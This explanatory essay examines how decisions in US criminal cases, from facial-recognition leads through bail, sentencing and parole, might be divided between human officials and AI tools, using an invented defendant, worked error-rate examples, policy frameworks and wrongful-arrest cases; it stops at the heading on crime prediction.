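# Dividing Decisions Between Humans and AI Across the Stages of a Criminal Case

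## The stages of a criminal case and the roles AI can play in them

A criminal case is a series of decisions that different officials make about one person. Police officers decide whether to follow a lead and whether to make an arrest. A prosecutor decides on charges, and a judge decides whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail. The series can continue for years, up to a parole board that may release a prisoner early. Each decision point is a stage, and the officials at each stage work mostly from what earlier officials wrote down.

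Artificial intelligence (AI) now informs many of these decisions in the United States. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes police software that drafts reports, products that help prosecutors manage evidence and choose charges, and courts that encounter both risk scores and language models. Researchers have studied risk assessment tools far more than the other kinds. These tools use facts about a person to estimate the chance of an outcome such as rearrest or missing a court date. Most of the measurements come from American courts, so the examples here are American. The law varies from state to state.

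*An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), which the research organisation RAND prepared for the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank, covers the whole field. It sorts tools by function rather than by technique or seller. The five functions are risk assessment and prediction; surveillance, monitoring and identification; analysis and decision support; operations and case management; and training, treatment and services. The taxonomy includes pilots, research projects and products merely on sale, so a tool's inclusion doesn't show that many agencies use it.

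### One case, from lead to parole

Carl Mercer is an invented defendant, aged 24, in an unnamed state that still has parole. Someone has broken into an electronics shop at night, and a camera recorded a few seconds of a face.

The detective runs a frame through facial recognition software (surveillance, monitoring and identification), which returns a list of similar faces with Mercer's near the top. In most places no legal standard governs a lead, so she may look into anyone she likes. Stopping Mercer on the street would require reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts, not just a hunch. She can take days or weeks, but she has little information. She passes on a note in the file that names a suspect.

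An arrest needs probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe Mercer committed the crime. An officer may judge this alone in a few minutes on the street, or a judge may read a short sworn statement and sign a warrant. Afterwards the officer writes the arrest report, perhaps from a draft that software made out of body-camera audio (operations and case management). The report is the first full account of the case, and nearly everyone who works on the case later will read it.

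The prosecutor then chooses between charging burglary, which is a felony, and lighter charges such as trespass and theft. The law again requires only probable cause, but under professional standards she should have enough admissible evidence to convict. In a busy office, she may spend only minutes on a routine file. She has the arrest report, Mercer's criminal record and possibly some video, and some offices could add a system that suggests charges based on the attributes of the case (analysis and decision support). She then files the charging document with the court.

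Within a day or two, Mercer usually appears before a judge or magistrate, who decides whether to release him based on whether he will come back to court and whether he endangers anyone in the meantime. Federal prosecutors who want to hold someone as dangerous must prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, while many state judges apply more loosely worded standards. The hearing often lasts only a few minutes. The judge knows the charge, the criminal record and whatever the lawyers manage to say, and in many courts also sees a pretrial risk score (risk assessment and prediction). The judge's order, with its conditions, stays in the file along with the score.

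The next stage is a plea or trial. Roughly 95 per cent of American felony convictions come from guilty pleas, so the prosecutor and the defendant settle most cases by bargaining, and a judge spends a few minutes checking that the plea is knowing and voluntary. At a trial, jurors would hear days of evidence and convict only if it left no reasonable doubt. Either side may use document-review software to search messages and footage (analysis and decision support). Mercer pleads guilty to burglary, and the record now includes a conviction.

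At sentencing, the judge picks a punishment within a range set by the legislature, often with the help of guidelines. Disputed facts usually need only be more likely true than not. This stage allows more time, typically weeks, for a probation officer to write a presentence report on Mercer's life and record. In some states the report includes a score estimating his chance of reoffending. The report goes with him to prison.

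Some years into a prison sentence, a parole board considers whether to release the prisoner early. Statutes give boards wide discretion, usually framed around public safety. Members may spend only minutes on a thick file that includes the presentence report, the prisoner's disciplinary record, courses completed, and often a new risk score. If they grant release, a parole officer enforces the conditions and receives the file, which could still contain a mistake from the original arrest report.

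### Formulas, learned models and language models

The software in Mercer's case is of very different kinds, and evidence about one kind may not carry over to another.

American courts and prisons have used risk assessment since at least the 1930s, according to The Appeal, a news site on criminal justice. For decades, psychologists or probation officers relied on their own judgement of the person. Scoring formulas later replaced part of that judgement with arithmetic. A hypothetical formula might give two points for a pending charge and one for each missed court date. Mercer has missed one date and has no pending charges, so he scores one point, and a table shows how often past defendants with that score failed to appear. A clerk can work this out on paper, and Mercer's lawyer can check it.

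Logistic regression is a more sophisticated method. A statistician fits weights to past cases, adds up the weighted facts into a total *z*, and converts the total into a chance with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the total starts at −2.5 and rises by 0.7 for each missed court date and by 0.4 for a pending charge. Mercer has one missed court date and no pending charge, so his total is −1.8, which converts to a chance of about 14 per cent.

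The boundary between actuarial tools and machine learning is partly a matter of taste. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, call a tool actuarial if analysts set its weights and machine learning if a program works them out from the data. By that definition, logistic regression is machine learning, even though the whole model fits on an index card. Larger learned models, such as random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, are much harder to follow by eye. Learning from records can also produce misleading scores. Atkinson and Casagrande describe a tool called the Static Risk Assessment that gave people convicted of murder a lower risk score because the data showed few later arrests for them, even though many of them were still in prison.

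Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take in and produce free text. Courts can use them to transcribe and summarise, and prosecutors can use them to remove references to race from case files. Atkinson and Casagrande found no sign that anyone uses language models, or any other deep neural networks, to produce risk scores in American criminal courts. Most risk tools in the 56 studies they reviewed were relatively simple models, and researchers mentioned logistic regression most often. The review covers published research rather than counting the tools courts have installed, but nothing in it suggests that simple models are being replaced.

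Whether such a formula counts as AI depends on the definition. Thomas and Fritsch (2025), in *Introduction and Summary*, a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, note that the European Union's definition separates AI from less sophisticated automated algorithms. Warren and colleagues deliberately include the formulas as forerunners of newer systems. The broader definition is more practical here because most of the evidence concerns these formulas.

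The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) provides a more useful check than the label, with five questions for an agency: can staff trace every step to the output, does the same input always give the same output, are all the inputs structured data, can the agency fully validate the system before using it, and is the system's logic fixed? An agency can answer yes to all five for a points formula, but would struggle to answer yes to any of them for a language model that summarises Mercer's file.

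### The ladder of AI roles

The same 14 per cent figure can be used very differently in Mercer's release hearing. The table lists the possible ways to divide the work between humans and AI, from the least AI involvement to the most.

| Role | Who does what | At Mercer's release hearing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Humans decide from the file and the hearing | The judge reads the report and hears the lawyers |
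| AI supplies information | The output describes the case and proposes nothing | The judge also sees "14 per cent chance of missing court" |
| AI recommends | The output proposes a decision; nothing happens until a human chooses | The judge sees "release with reminders" and writes an order |
| AI sets a default | The proposed decision takes effect unless a human overrides it | Mercer goes home unless the judge steps in |
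| AI decides some cases and defers the rest | A rule fixes which cases the AI settles and which go to a human | Everyone under 15 per cent goes home without a hearing; a judge sees the others |
| AI decides alone | No human reviews the individual case | The score settles release or jail for everyone |

A recommendation and a default differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If the AI only makes a recommendation, Mercer still waits for a decision. With a default he already has one, and a judge who disagrees has to do extra work to change it.

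Warren and colleagues use a coarser scale of three tags: decision support only, human review required, and fully automated. They put pretrial risk scores, charging recommendations and sentencing recommendations under human review, in keeping with their view that algorithms alone should never determine guilt, charges or sentence. They tag tasks such as fingerprint matching, licence-plate reading and court reminders as fully automated. They also cite a general five-level scale for AI agents, which runs from a tool that the user directs at all times to a system that acts with no human intervention. Neither scale has a separate category for the default.

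The taxonomy's tags apply to types of tool, but the role a tool plays depends on local rules. Recidivism prediction, for example, is tagged "human review required". In Louisiana, however, prisoners whose convictions predate August 2024 must score as low risk on a computerised tool before the parole board will consider them. The news organisation ProPublica reported that no other state uses scores to exclude people automatically. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that some prisoners are ineligible for parole consideration because of their score, although some of them are released later under mandatory good-time release. Here AI decides some cases and defers the rest, since the score alone can rule a prisoner out and the board considers only those who pass.

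In the middle of the ladder, a lot depends on whether the human can do the job. The Council on Criminal Justice defines meaningful human oversight as review with access to information, sufficient time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. Mercer's judge has the authority to override, but with four minutes for the hearing, she may not have enough time.

### Error terms

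Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom a tool has marked as high risk. A year later the figures look like this (they and Mercer are both invented).

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Low risk | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the outcome is in the whole group, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. A false positive is a person treated as a risk who would have caused no harm. There are 140 of them, about 16 per cent of the 900 who were not rearrested. A false negative is a person treated as safe who then causes harm. There are 40 of them, or 40 per cent of those rearrested. Real courts cannot complete this table, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released.

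A risk tool is calibrated if the chances it states match how often people are rearrested. Of the 200 high-risk people, 60 (30 per cent) were rearrested, compared with 5 per cent of the low-risk people. The tool would be calibrated if it had stated chances of 30 per cent and 5 per cent for the two groups. It would still have 140 false positives, because 70 per cent of the high-risk group were not rearrested.

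Rare outcomes make this much worse. Suppose the tool has the same error rates but predicts a violent crime with a base rate of 2 per cent. Among 1,000 people, it catches 12 of the 20 who go on to commit one and wrongly marks about 152 of the other 980. Only about 7 per cent of the people it marks go on to commit the crime. Violence before trial is so rare, according to a post on the legal site FindLaw, that virtually no statistical model can identify people who are more likely than not to commit it.

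The remaining two terms concern the human who reads the output. An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, so a judge who goes against 30 of 100 recommendations has an override rate of 30 per cent. Rates vary widely. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study of pretrial tools in which 15 per cent of judges followed the recommendation less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed it more than 70 per cent of the time.

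Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A judge with a good tool should agree with it often, so how often she overrides it is not enough to measure this bias. The measure is how many more mistakes she makes with the tool than without it in cases where the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool gives bad advice in 20 cases out of 100, and the judge would decide 15 of those 20 correctly without it but only 8 with it. Automation bias then accounts for seven extra mistakes.

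## How to decide whether a human or an AI should make a decision

A tool that works well at a release hearing may be useless at a trial, so legislatures and courts have to choose between a human and an AI at each stage. Six tests can help them choose.

### Six tests

Some decisions depend on a prediction, and others on what a person did or deserves. At Mercer's release hearing, the judge has to estimate whether he will come back to court, and the records of past defendants are directly relevant. If he had gone to trial, jurors would have had to decide whether he was the man in the shop. The fact that many men with his age and record commit burglaries doesn't prove that he committed this one. At sentencing, the judge has to predict how likely Mercer is to reoffend, but also decide how many years a burglary deserves, which is a moral judgement that data about past burglars can't settle.

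People also need to be able to check whether a prediction was right. Court records show within months whether a defendant turned up. Reoffending is harder to measure because many crimes go unreported and more policing tends to produce more arrests. No later event shows whether a sentence was fair. A model trained on past sentences can learn to imitate judges, but even a perfect imitation would repeat their mistakes.

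Another consideration is who has the relevant facts. At the release hearing, the judge may hear Mercer's sister offer him a room and a lift to court, which no database has a field to record. A prosecutor screening a routine file has much less of an advantage over software, since she has never met Mercer and reads mostly what software could also process.

Errors differ in how much harm they do and whether anyone can undo them. A wrong name on a list of leads wastes an afternoon of a detective's time if she then drops it. A defendant who is wrongly detained loses days or months, and perhaps a job, and a later release doesn't restore any of that. Wrongful convictions can take years to overturn.

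The person affected should also be able to contest the decision. Mercer's lawyer can tell the judge that he missed the court date on his record because he was in the hospital. Nobody can raise an objection like this at the investigation stage, because Mercer doesn't know that a computer has put his face on a list.

Lastly, someone has to be accountable for the decision. A judge signs the release order, and a higher court can review it. If the judge blames the AI's score and the vendor replies that the judge made the decision, nobody is accountable.

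The prediction test comes first rather than counting as one score among six, because a tool's predictive accuracy is irrelevant when a decision isn't a prediction. When it is, the other five tests help to settle how large a role an AI should have. Court reminders do well on all of them. Release before trial is a prediction with a checkable outcome, but the errors are serious and the human may know something important, which is why it attracts so much of the research and argument.

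### What the judge knows and the tool does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, formalize the question of who has the relevant facts. They reviewed research, mostly American, on risk assessment in release, sentencing and parole decisions. In their notation, Y is the outcome a court wants to predict, such as a missed court date. X is the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. U is the relevant facts missing from the data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. Noise, ε, is whatever sways a judge without helping her much to predict the outcome, such as her tiredness or the defendant's manner.

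The tool's prediction is then Ŷ_M = f(X), and the judge's is Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the ways the tool and the judge turn information into a prediction. The judge gains accuracy from U but loses some to ε. She may also weigh X less consistently than a formula, which gives a missed court date the same weight on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning. On accuracy alone, a human should make the prediction only if U improves it more than the noise and inconsistency worsen it.

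Judges have trouble telling U from ε. Suppose Mercer seems sorry. His expression belongs in U if defendants who seem sorry behave better; otherwise it is noise and belongs in ε. A judge who handles hundreds of cases a year without hearing how most of them turned out can't easily learn which. Some judges seem better at this than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that judges who outperformed a tool's recommendations were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances, while those who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak predictor of misconduct.

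Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that language models could in theory use free text such as clinical reports, which would move some of U into X. But that text may also contain noise introduced by its author.

### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also separate three questions: whether a tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a human, and whether a human makes better decisions with it. Answering yes to one question does not mean the answer to the next is also yes.

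Researchers usually measure how well a tool predicts with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who missed court than to a randomly chosen one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A review of six pretrial tools by Desmarais and colleagues (2021) found values between 0.64 and 0.73. The tools predict better than chance, but they put many pairs of defendants in the wrong order.

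A tool with an AUC of 0.70 could still predict worse than the judge. It is hard to check, because a judge's order doesn't show what she predicted. She may give a low-risk person a prison sentence because the crime was grave. Outcomes are also missing for jailed people, which is called the selective labels problem. If judges jail people partly because of factors missing from the data (U), researchers can't assume that the jailed would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics (X).

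Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by giving a formula and paid participants the same short description of each defendant. The participants are sometimes as accurate as the formula and sometimes less accurate. They did relatively well in Dressel and Farid (2018), but they were told immediately whether each answer was right, and judges don't get that feedback. In experiments without it, people were considerably less accurate. The descriptions also leave out nearly everything that belongs in U or ε, so the experiments can't show which of the two matters more in a real courtroom.

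Even when a tool is more accurate than the human, the human may ignore it, or follow it in exactly the cases where it is wrong. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that volunteers changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people with advice were more accurate than people without it, but much less accurate than the algorithm alone. In the first randomised trial in a real court, described in a later section, giving judges a tool did not significantly change their error rates.

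A tool that predicts worse than the judge can still help her if it makes different mistakes, much as a spelling checker can catch a good writer's typos.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared these steps to the phases of a drug trial, which move from basic safety to a comparison with existing treatment and then to results in ordinary use. Agencies often announce results from the early phases only. Michigan's prison department scheduled a pilot of a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels, starting on December 1, 2026. Officials expect its predictions of future violence to be about 30 per cent more accurate, but Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that their announcement doesn't explain how they calculated the figure. Even if the figure is right, it covers only prediction, and the pilot would need to test whether staff who use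 the system put the right people in the right units.

### Weighing one kind of error against the other

Even a complete set of error counts may not show who decides better. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 200 would reoffend if released. The judge releases 100 of those 200 and detains 240 people who would have caused no harm. The AI releases 80 of the 200 and detains 280 people who would have caused no harm.

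The AI catches 20 more offenders than the judge but jails 40 more harmless people. Let *w* be the number of wrongful detentions that count as much as one missed offender. The judge's errors then total 100*w* + 240 and the AI's total 80*w* + 280. These are equal when *w* is 2, so the AI is better only if a missed offender counts more than twice as much as a wrongful detention. For example, when *w* is 5, the judge's total is 740 and the AI's is 680. When *w* is 1, the judge's total is 340 and the AI's is 360.

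Simply counting mistakes still means choosing a weight of 1, and nothing in the data supports that weight over any other.

The weight, *w*, also determines how risky someone must be before detention is worthwhile. If *p* is the chance that a person will do harm, detention is worthwhile on this reckoning when *p* × *w* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is greater than 1 / (1 + *w*). The cut-off is 33 per cent with a weight of 2 and about 17 per cent with a weight of 5. Mercer's 14 per cent chance of missing court would justify jail only if one missed date were worse than about six needless detentions, which few people would accept.

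Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore treat the choice of cut-off as a question of values, not an empirical one. They describe differences between judges in the same terms. Strict judges accept more wrongful detentions to avoid missing offenders, and lenient judges do the reverse. Each judge already weighs one error against the other, usually without saying how, so a defendant's chances depend on which judge hears the case. A tool with a fixed cut-off applies the same weighting to every defendant. That is an improvement only if a body with the authority to set the weighting, such as a legislature, has done so openly. Otherwise the vendor or whoever installs the software will set it by default.

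A single weight is too crude for real use, because missing a future murderer is far worse than missing a future shoplifter, and a year in jail is far worse than a weekend. Some people would say a court shouldn't weigh the two errors against each other at all, because the state is responsible for jailing a harmless man but not for a crime committed by a man it released. The rules of criminal trials lean towards this view. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That implies a weight of one tenth, so a court would have to be about 91 per cent sure before it convicted.

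### Dividing cases instead of stages

With deferral, a court uses a rule to divide the cases at a stage between the judge and the AI. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 defendants have ordinary cases with good records, while the other 300 have something unusual about them. The totals for the judge and the AI in this table are the same as before.

| Who decides | 700 ordinary cases | 300 unusual cases | All 1,000 |
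|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 70 missed, 160 wrongly detained | 30 missed, 80 wrongly detained | 100 missed, 240 wrongly detained |
| AI | 40 missed, 150 wrongly detained | 40 missed, 130 wrongly detained | 80 missed, 280 wrongly detained |
| AI for ordinary cases, judge for unusual ones | 40 missed, 150 wrongly detained | 30 missed, 80 wrongly detained | 70 missed, 230 wrongly detained |

The divided arrangement makes fewer errors of both kinds than either the judge or the AI alone, so it is better however the two kinds are weighted. People who disagree about how bad a wrongful detention is could still agree to use this arrangement.

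Rambachan (2024) found something similar in real data on pretrial release. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where the judges made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing all of their decisions improved results depended on the policy preferences he assumed. He also estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. He simulated these changes on past cases, and no court has tried them.

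The rule is hard to write because U, by definition, isn't in the data, so no rule can send a case to the judge because of Mercer's sister and her spare room. The rule has to rely on recorded signs that unrecorded facts may matter, such as a very thin file or a lawyer's request for a hearing. If it relies on the tool's confidence instead, it will mishandle cases where the tool is confident and wrong. The judge also stops seeing ordinary cases and may lose her sense of what one looks like.

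Agencies can also divide cases by what is at stake. The COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports community policing, describes a police department that uses Draft One, a program that drafts reports, only for minor incidents that don't lead to an arrest. Prosecutors had advised caution with serious cases, and some wanted to see how defence lawyers would attack AI-drafted reports in court. Restricting the software to minor incidents limits the damage from its errors while people find out where it is accurate.

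The same idea supports letting an AI release low-risk people at release hearings while allowing only a judge to jail anyone. A person released by mistake can still hurt someone, but no one would lose their liberty without a human decision.

### Whether a human should decide even when the AI is more accurate

The reasons given so far have mostly been about accuracy. But many people think that some decisions, usually those about punishment, belong to humans for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

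Part of the argument for a human judge is that a judge who jails Mercer can tell him why and listen to his answer. A points formula can show which facts raised his score, but not why those facts should count against him. Language models have weakened this argument because they can write a fluent justification for almost any ruling, though the reasons they write may not be the ones that produced the ruling.

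Judges, too, may give reasons that differ from what drives their decisions. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Beebe (2006) found a similar pattern in American trademark cases, where courts claim to apply tests with as many as thirteen factors but appear to use two. People can see more accurately what counts in a decision when it is made with a formula short enough to fit on an index card. Still, a judge's stated reason has some use even when it isn't the real cause, because a higher court can check whether it is lawful and supported by the facts.

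Dignity is harder to define. The idea is that a person facing prison should be judged by someone who understands what prison is and treats him as an individual, rather than as one of many people with the same score. The usual reply is that judges also generalise from past defendants, only less carefully. That reply works for the predictive part of a decision, but not for the part where a court condemns someone for what he did, since condemnation seems to require a person to do it.

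Mercy depends on noticing a reason for leniency that nobody wrote into the rules, which a human can do on the spot. But the same discretion also lets a judge be harsh, and defendants can't rely on getting a merciful one. Studies of American asylum cases have found very large differences between judges in randomly assigned cases. Experiments with judges and jurors have also found bias against people from other groups and anchoring, in which a judgement shifts towards an irrelevant number.

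Accountability and legitimacy can be reasons to have a human decide. Voters and higher courts can hold a judge responsible, and people may accept a decision they dislike if it comes from an institution they recognise. But human approval adds very little of either if the person had only four minutes to review the case and agreed with the AI's recommendation.

The law professor Aziz Huq examined these arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found no general case for a right to a human decision. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning that the state would owe people a properly built and tested tool. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, went further in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argued that if expert readers find an AI judge's written opinions as persuasive as those of human judges, the process behind them shouldn't matter. Cass Sunstein made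 a more practical argument in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019). He suggested that judges give too much weight to the current charge because it comes to mind most easily, and that an algorithm can avoid this mistake.

Sunstein's argument is strong for predictions, where outcomes can prove a judge wrong. Volokh's argument would extend to verdicts and sentences, but it relies on persuasion as the measure of quality. Persuasion is a reasonable test of an argument about what a statute means, but a worse test of whether Mercer was in the shop, because a well-written opinion can be wrong about that and still convince everyone who reads it. So the case for a human decider is strongest for guilt and punishment, where no later event would reveal that an AI decides badly. When the question is whether someone will miss a court date, the main reason to involve a human is so that he can get a person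 to listen if the estimate looks wrong.

### How the Council and RAND sort uses

The Council on Criminal Justice published its decision framework in March 2026 as voluntary guidance for agencies considering buying or using AI. An agency first states the problem it wants to solve and why a solution without AI wouldn't work as well. It then screens for prohibited uses with six questions. Two closely match the tests above: whether the system makes autonomous decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, and whether it impairs a person's right to contest or appeal a decision. The others cover evasion of constitutional protections, surveillance of lawful activity, discrimination, and systematic harm to human dignity. If the answer to any of the six is yes, the agency should not use the system unless it can document that it has removed the problem.

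In Louisiana, a score can keep some prisoners from going before the parole board. For this rule, the answer to the question about liberty seems to be yes, unless those prisoners have another way to get a human to review their case.

The agency then rates the remaining systems for risk and for opportunity.

| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Careful implementation, with every safeguard in place | Generally avoid |
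| **Low risk** | Standard deployment | Evaluate costs and benefits first |

The Council deliberately made substantial risk a wide category. On a scale of one to ten it might start at four, and it covers nearly anything that influences a stop, arrest, charge, detention, sentence or parole decision. Substantial opportunity requires evidence from pilots or independent research that the system improves on current practice. Based on what Michigan has announced so far, the 30 per cent figure would not be enough. A risky but promising system needs written approval from the head of the agency, validation by experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency, a way for people to challenge decisions that the AI influenced, and a full reassessment every year.

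The Council also tells agencies to compare a system with what they do now, because a high-stakes decision doesn't automatically become riskier when AI is involved. This is sound advice, and it essentially means asking whether a human decides better with the tool. But it is hard to reconcile with the risk questions, which put a release tool in the substantial category no matter how good the judges it advises are. Even a tool that clearly improves on the judges' decisions would have to meet the heavier requirements.

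In September 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice followed up with *Critical Case Studies*, which applies the framework to three hypothetical uses of technology, namely software that drafts police reports, general-purpose AI tools in a public defender's office, and AI that classifies prisoners. The case studies don't approve or reject any product or type of technology, on the grounds that the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and with how much oversight.

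All three uses probably count as substantial risk under the framework's questions. A police report can influence the charge, a public defender's files contain sensitive personal data, and a prisoner's classification affects which programmes he can join. Yet a lawyer using a chatbot to search case law is very different from a prison using a score to choose someone's security level. The risk rating hardly distinguishes these uses, so the distinction has to come from the human's role in each. Whatever a system's rating, the Council wants its output presented as a recommendation and each override recorded with the reason for it. Under these requirements, an AI could rarely decide a case alone.

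Warren and colleagues at RAND set a stricter rule, mentioned earlier, that algorithms alone should never determine guilt, charges or sentences. When AI informs such a decision, they want courts to disclose this in their findings and defence lawyers to have full access to the tool and its reasoning. Guilt and sentence belong on that list by the prediction test, since neither is simply a forecast. Charging belongs there too, because it involves judging what the conduct deserves and no later event shows that a charge was right. Parole and pretrial detention are not on the list, although the Council's screen would cover both. The word "alone" also leaves a gap, because a judge could comply with the rule by signing every recommendation without reading the file.

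## Investigation, arrest and charging

Before a judge decides whether to release someone, police and prosecutors have decided whom to suspect, whom to arrest and what to charge, often quickly and with no defence lawyer involved. Software now helps with all three decisions.

### Facial recognition

A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a surveillance camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers called a template and compares it with the templates of photographs in a database. It returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, each with a similarity score. An analyst should then compare the candidates with the probe image by eye, and a detective should look for other evidence before anyone makes an arrest.

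A similarity score of 93 per cent measures how close two templates are, but is easy to misread as a 93 per cent chance that they show the same person. Suppose only one innocent face in a million would score that highly against a particular probe image. Florida's FACES database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so a search would find about 38 innocent faces scoring that highly, and only innocent faces if the culprit isn't in the database.

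The case of Robert Dillon shows how the human checks can fail. This account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union filed for him, so it gives only his side. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to get a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the sheriff's office apparently ran these photographs through a facial recognition program, then told the investigating officer that they showed a 93 per cent match to Dillon. The complaint alleges that the sergeant didn't mention the other candidates, their scores or the poor quality of the image.

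Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, but the restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. When the officer phoned him, Dillon denied everything and said he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Police then showed the manager six photographs, one of them Dillon's. She had been busy that night and hadn't heard everything the man said to the girl, but she wrote that she was 100 per cent sure it was Dillon. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. A search of licence-plate cameras did not find Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. According to the complaint, the officer left the phone call and the licence-plate search out of his arrest warrant application. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024 and faced months of prosecution before the charges were dropped.

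The manager's choice adds little evidence against Dillon beyond the software's match, because the software selected him for his resemblance to the man in the footage. Police normally choose the other photographs in an array, called fillers, to resemble the suspect. An innocent man found by the software will therefore tend to look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, and an honest witness is likely to pick him.

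An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a suspect has a 20 per cent chance of being the culprit, and witnesses pick out the real culprit 60 per cent of the time. If police found the suspect through a stolen laptop he had sold, then if he were innocent he would look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time. An identification would raise the chance that he is the culprit from 20 to 60 per cent. If police found him through facial recognition, a witness might pick him 45 per cent of the time if he were innocent, and an identification would raise the chance to only 25 per cent.

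Even a witness who saw the culprit in person can identify the wrong man. The New York Times reported in 2025 that a victim had identified Trevis Williams as the man who exposed himself to her. The culprit was about 5 feet 6 inches tall. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches, and data from his phone put him about 12 miles away. In an earlier Detroit case, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, police showed a photo of Robert Williams to a security contractor who had seen the culprit only in the same poor footage that the software had used.

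Dillon's complaint counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false facial recognition match. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array. These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many lead to the right person. The count may also miss innocent people who pleaded guilty. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, said people charged after a face scan and a lineup are often under significant pressure to plead guilty (Fortune, 2024).

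Many departments already tell officers that a face recognition match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach had a written policy saying so but, according to the complaint, it didn't explain what other evidence an officer needed. The police in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy when a detective arrested the wrong man for cheque fraud. In November 2026, a federal judge let that man's lawsuit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

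Much then depends on what counts as corroboration. Detroit has the clearest answer, which it accepted in 2024 to settle Robert Williams's lawsuit. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* explains that Detroit police may not arrest someone because of a match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. They also need independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they hold a lineup. That evidence should have nothing to do with the suspect's face. In Mercer's case, goods from the electronics shop found in his flat would qualify, but the shopkeeper picking out his photograph would not.

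Checks like these take little effort relative to the harm they prevent. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes how Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail in Tennessee and North Dakota after a false match linked her to bank fraud. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crime.

### AI-drafted police reports

Programs such as Draft One, which the police technology company Axon sells, transcribe the audio from an officer's body camera. A language model turns the transcript into a written account, with gaps for details that the officer has to supply. The officer corrects the draft and signs it as a true account. Officers in several New Jersey towns now draft incident reports with AI, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

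The officer's review is the only check, and some errors are much easier to spot than others. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background. Any officer would catch that, but if two brothers shout at each other and the draft attributes a threat to the wrong one, a tired officer could easily miss it. Omissions are even harder to notice. A microphone doesn't record a man silently reaching into his pocket, so it will be missing from the draft unless the officer remembers to add it.

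Vendors sell these programs mainly as a way to save time. Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *No Man's Hand*, a randomised trial in a New Hampshire police department, and found that AI assistance had no significant effect on how long officers took to write reports. An officer in Heber City estimated that the software saved him six to eight hours a week, but his estimate had no comparison group. Language models have improved a great deal since the New Hampshire trial, so a new trial might find time savings.

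Accuracy is harder to measure. Officers also make mistakes when they write reports without help, so a fair test would compare both kinds of report with the video and count omissions as well as false statements.

The biggest dispute is whether police should keep the AI's first draft. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon had designed Draft One not to save it. If a signed report says that Mercer ran when he saw the police, his lawyer then cannot find out whether the officer wrote that sentence or only failed to delete it. An Axon manager had said that stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. But the chance that a draft would help the defence is a reason to keep it. California has required departments to retain the first draft since January 2026, under a law that a later section covers.

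Police chiefs would also need the AI's drafts to tell whether officers are reviewing its work or only signing it. A department can compare the drafts with the signed reports to see how much its officers change. It could also plant a few obvious errors in drafts during training and count how many officers catch them.

### Crime prediction

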